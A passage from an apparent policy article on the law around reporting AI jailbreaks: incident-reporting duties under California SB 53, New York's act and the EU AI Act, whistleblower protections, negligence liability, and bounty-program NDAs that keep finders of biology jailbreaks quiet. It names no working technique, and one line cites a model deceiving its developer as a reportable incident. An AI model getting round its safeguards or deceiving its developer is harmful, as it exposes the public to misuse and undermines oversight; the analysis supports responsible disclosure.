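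| EU AI Act | Duties for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Workers and some contractors, through the EU's whistleblower directive |

A jailbreak that has not hurt anyone generally doesn't trigger these duties. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. New York's amended act largely follows California's definitions. Under EU rules, a serious incident involves harm such as death, damage to health or disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could learn of a universal biology jailbreak, take three months to fix it and have nothing to report under any of these rules if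 nobody used it to cause harm.

SB 53 may still help indirectly. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It also forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The rule on contracts could help an Anthropic employee who handles biology jailbreaks, but probably not a bounty participant, who isn't an employee.

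A participant in the EU may be better protected. The whistleblower directive covers self-employed people who learn of a breach through their work, and a contract can't take away its protection. They should normally report to the company or the authorities before going public. Whether bounty hunting counts as work for this purpose is untested, and the participant would still need to point to a breach of the act, such as a developer's failure to address a serious risk it knew about.

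None of these laws clearly protects a finder who warns a competing developer. A finder who learned under an OpenAI contract that a jailbreak prompt also worked on Gemini could probably report a suspected violation to a regulator, but not send the prompt to Google. The NDA exception that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would therefore give finders a right that the new laws don't.

### Whether reports make developers liable

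Someone harmed by an attacker who used a jailbroken model might sue the developer for negligence, and would need to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A finder's report could be strong evidence, because it would prove that the developer knew of the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this gives developers a perverse reason not to acknowledge reports. They quote a warning from legal scholars that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

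US courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could block a jailbreak for $200,000, and an attack would cause $1 billion of damage. The developer would be negligent not to block it if the chance of such an attack was greater than one in 5,000. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but a report that describes a working jailbreak raises any reasonable estimate of *P*. It may also lower *B* by showing the developer what to block.

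The plaintiff would also have to prove that the jailbreak contributed to the harm, which might be difficult without the developer's logs. A lawyer who thinks only about lawsuits could conclude that it is safest to receive few reports and keep few records.

But a report leaves a record even if the company ignores it. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, the automated reply gave him a dated record that the company's system had received his message. If someone later caused harm with that jailbreak, xAI would have trouble arguing that it could not have known. A jury would probably be kinder to a company that had read the email, tried to fix the problem and written down why the first attempt failed.

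A company without a reporting channel avoids some of these records, but a plaintiff could argue that a careful developer would have had one. That argument becomes stronger as competitors open their own channels. Software vendors face the same problem with reports of security flaws, and many run disclosure programs anyway. The EU also requires developers of the most capable models to conduct and document adversarial testing, so those developers can't avoid creating records altogether.

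Fear of lawsuits affects lobbying. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their most advanced models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic lobbied against the bill and that a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI backed away from the bill after a public backlash.

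Such a law could make developers less afraid to accept reports, but it would also remove one of their reasons to act on them. A better law would protect a company only if it investigated reports promptly and fixed what it reasonably could. Liability is probably not the only reason for secrecy, since Anthropic opposed the shield while imposing an NDA on its bounty participants.

Regulators can demand the same records that plaintiffs can. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can subpoena a company's documents and compel its executives to testify.

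That power could make a company's lawyers nervous about every email that describes a jailbreak. It also makes ignoring them riskier, because the commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. A developer that advertises strong safeguards but leaves reports of failures unread might have to explain why.

### How much of the silence is legal fear

Legal fear probably explains only a modest share of the silence among finders who have signed no agreement. Many people post jailbreaks openly, and account bans are the only penalty that developers are known to impose regularly. A ban is a nuisance for a hobbyist but can ruin a study that depends on months of access to one model. University researchers are also more likely to be stopped by a lawyer or ethics board. Safe harbors would help them most, especially if they protected accounts from bans.

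Bounty participants stay quiet far more because of their contracts than because of computer-misuse law, which they have little reason to fear since they have permission to test the model. They agreed to stay quiet, often before they knew what they would find, and they could lose a reward or future work by speaking.

The developers' motives are harder to separate, since a company will seldom admit publicly that it is avoiding evidence. The same negligence law applies to hacking and biology jailbreaks, yet Anthropic's program for hacking jailbreaks is far more open than its program for biology ones. The larger potential damages from a biological attack, the greater danger of publishing a biology prompt, and government pressure over hacking may all contribute to the difference. Still, the law didn't prevent Anthropic from opening the hacking program. Developers could change their contracts to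 let finders discuss fixed jailbreaks, without waiting for Congress or the Copyright Office.
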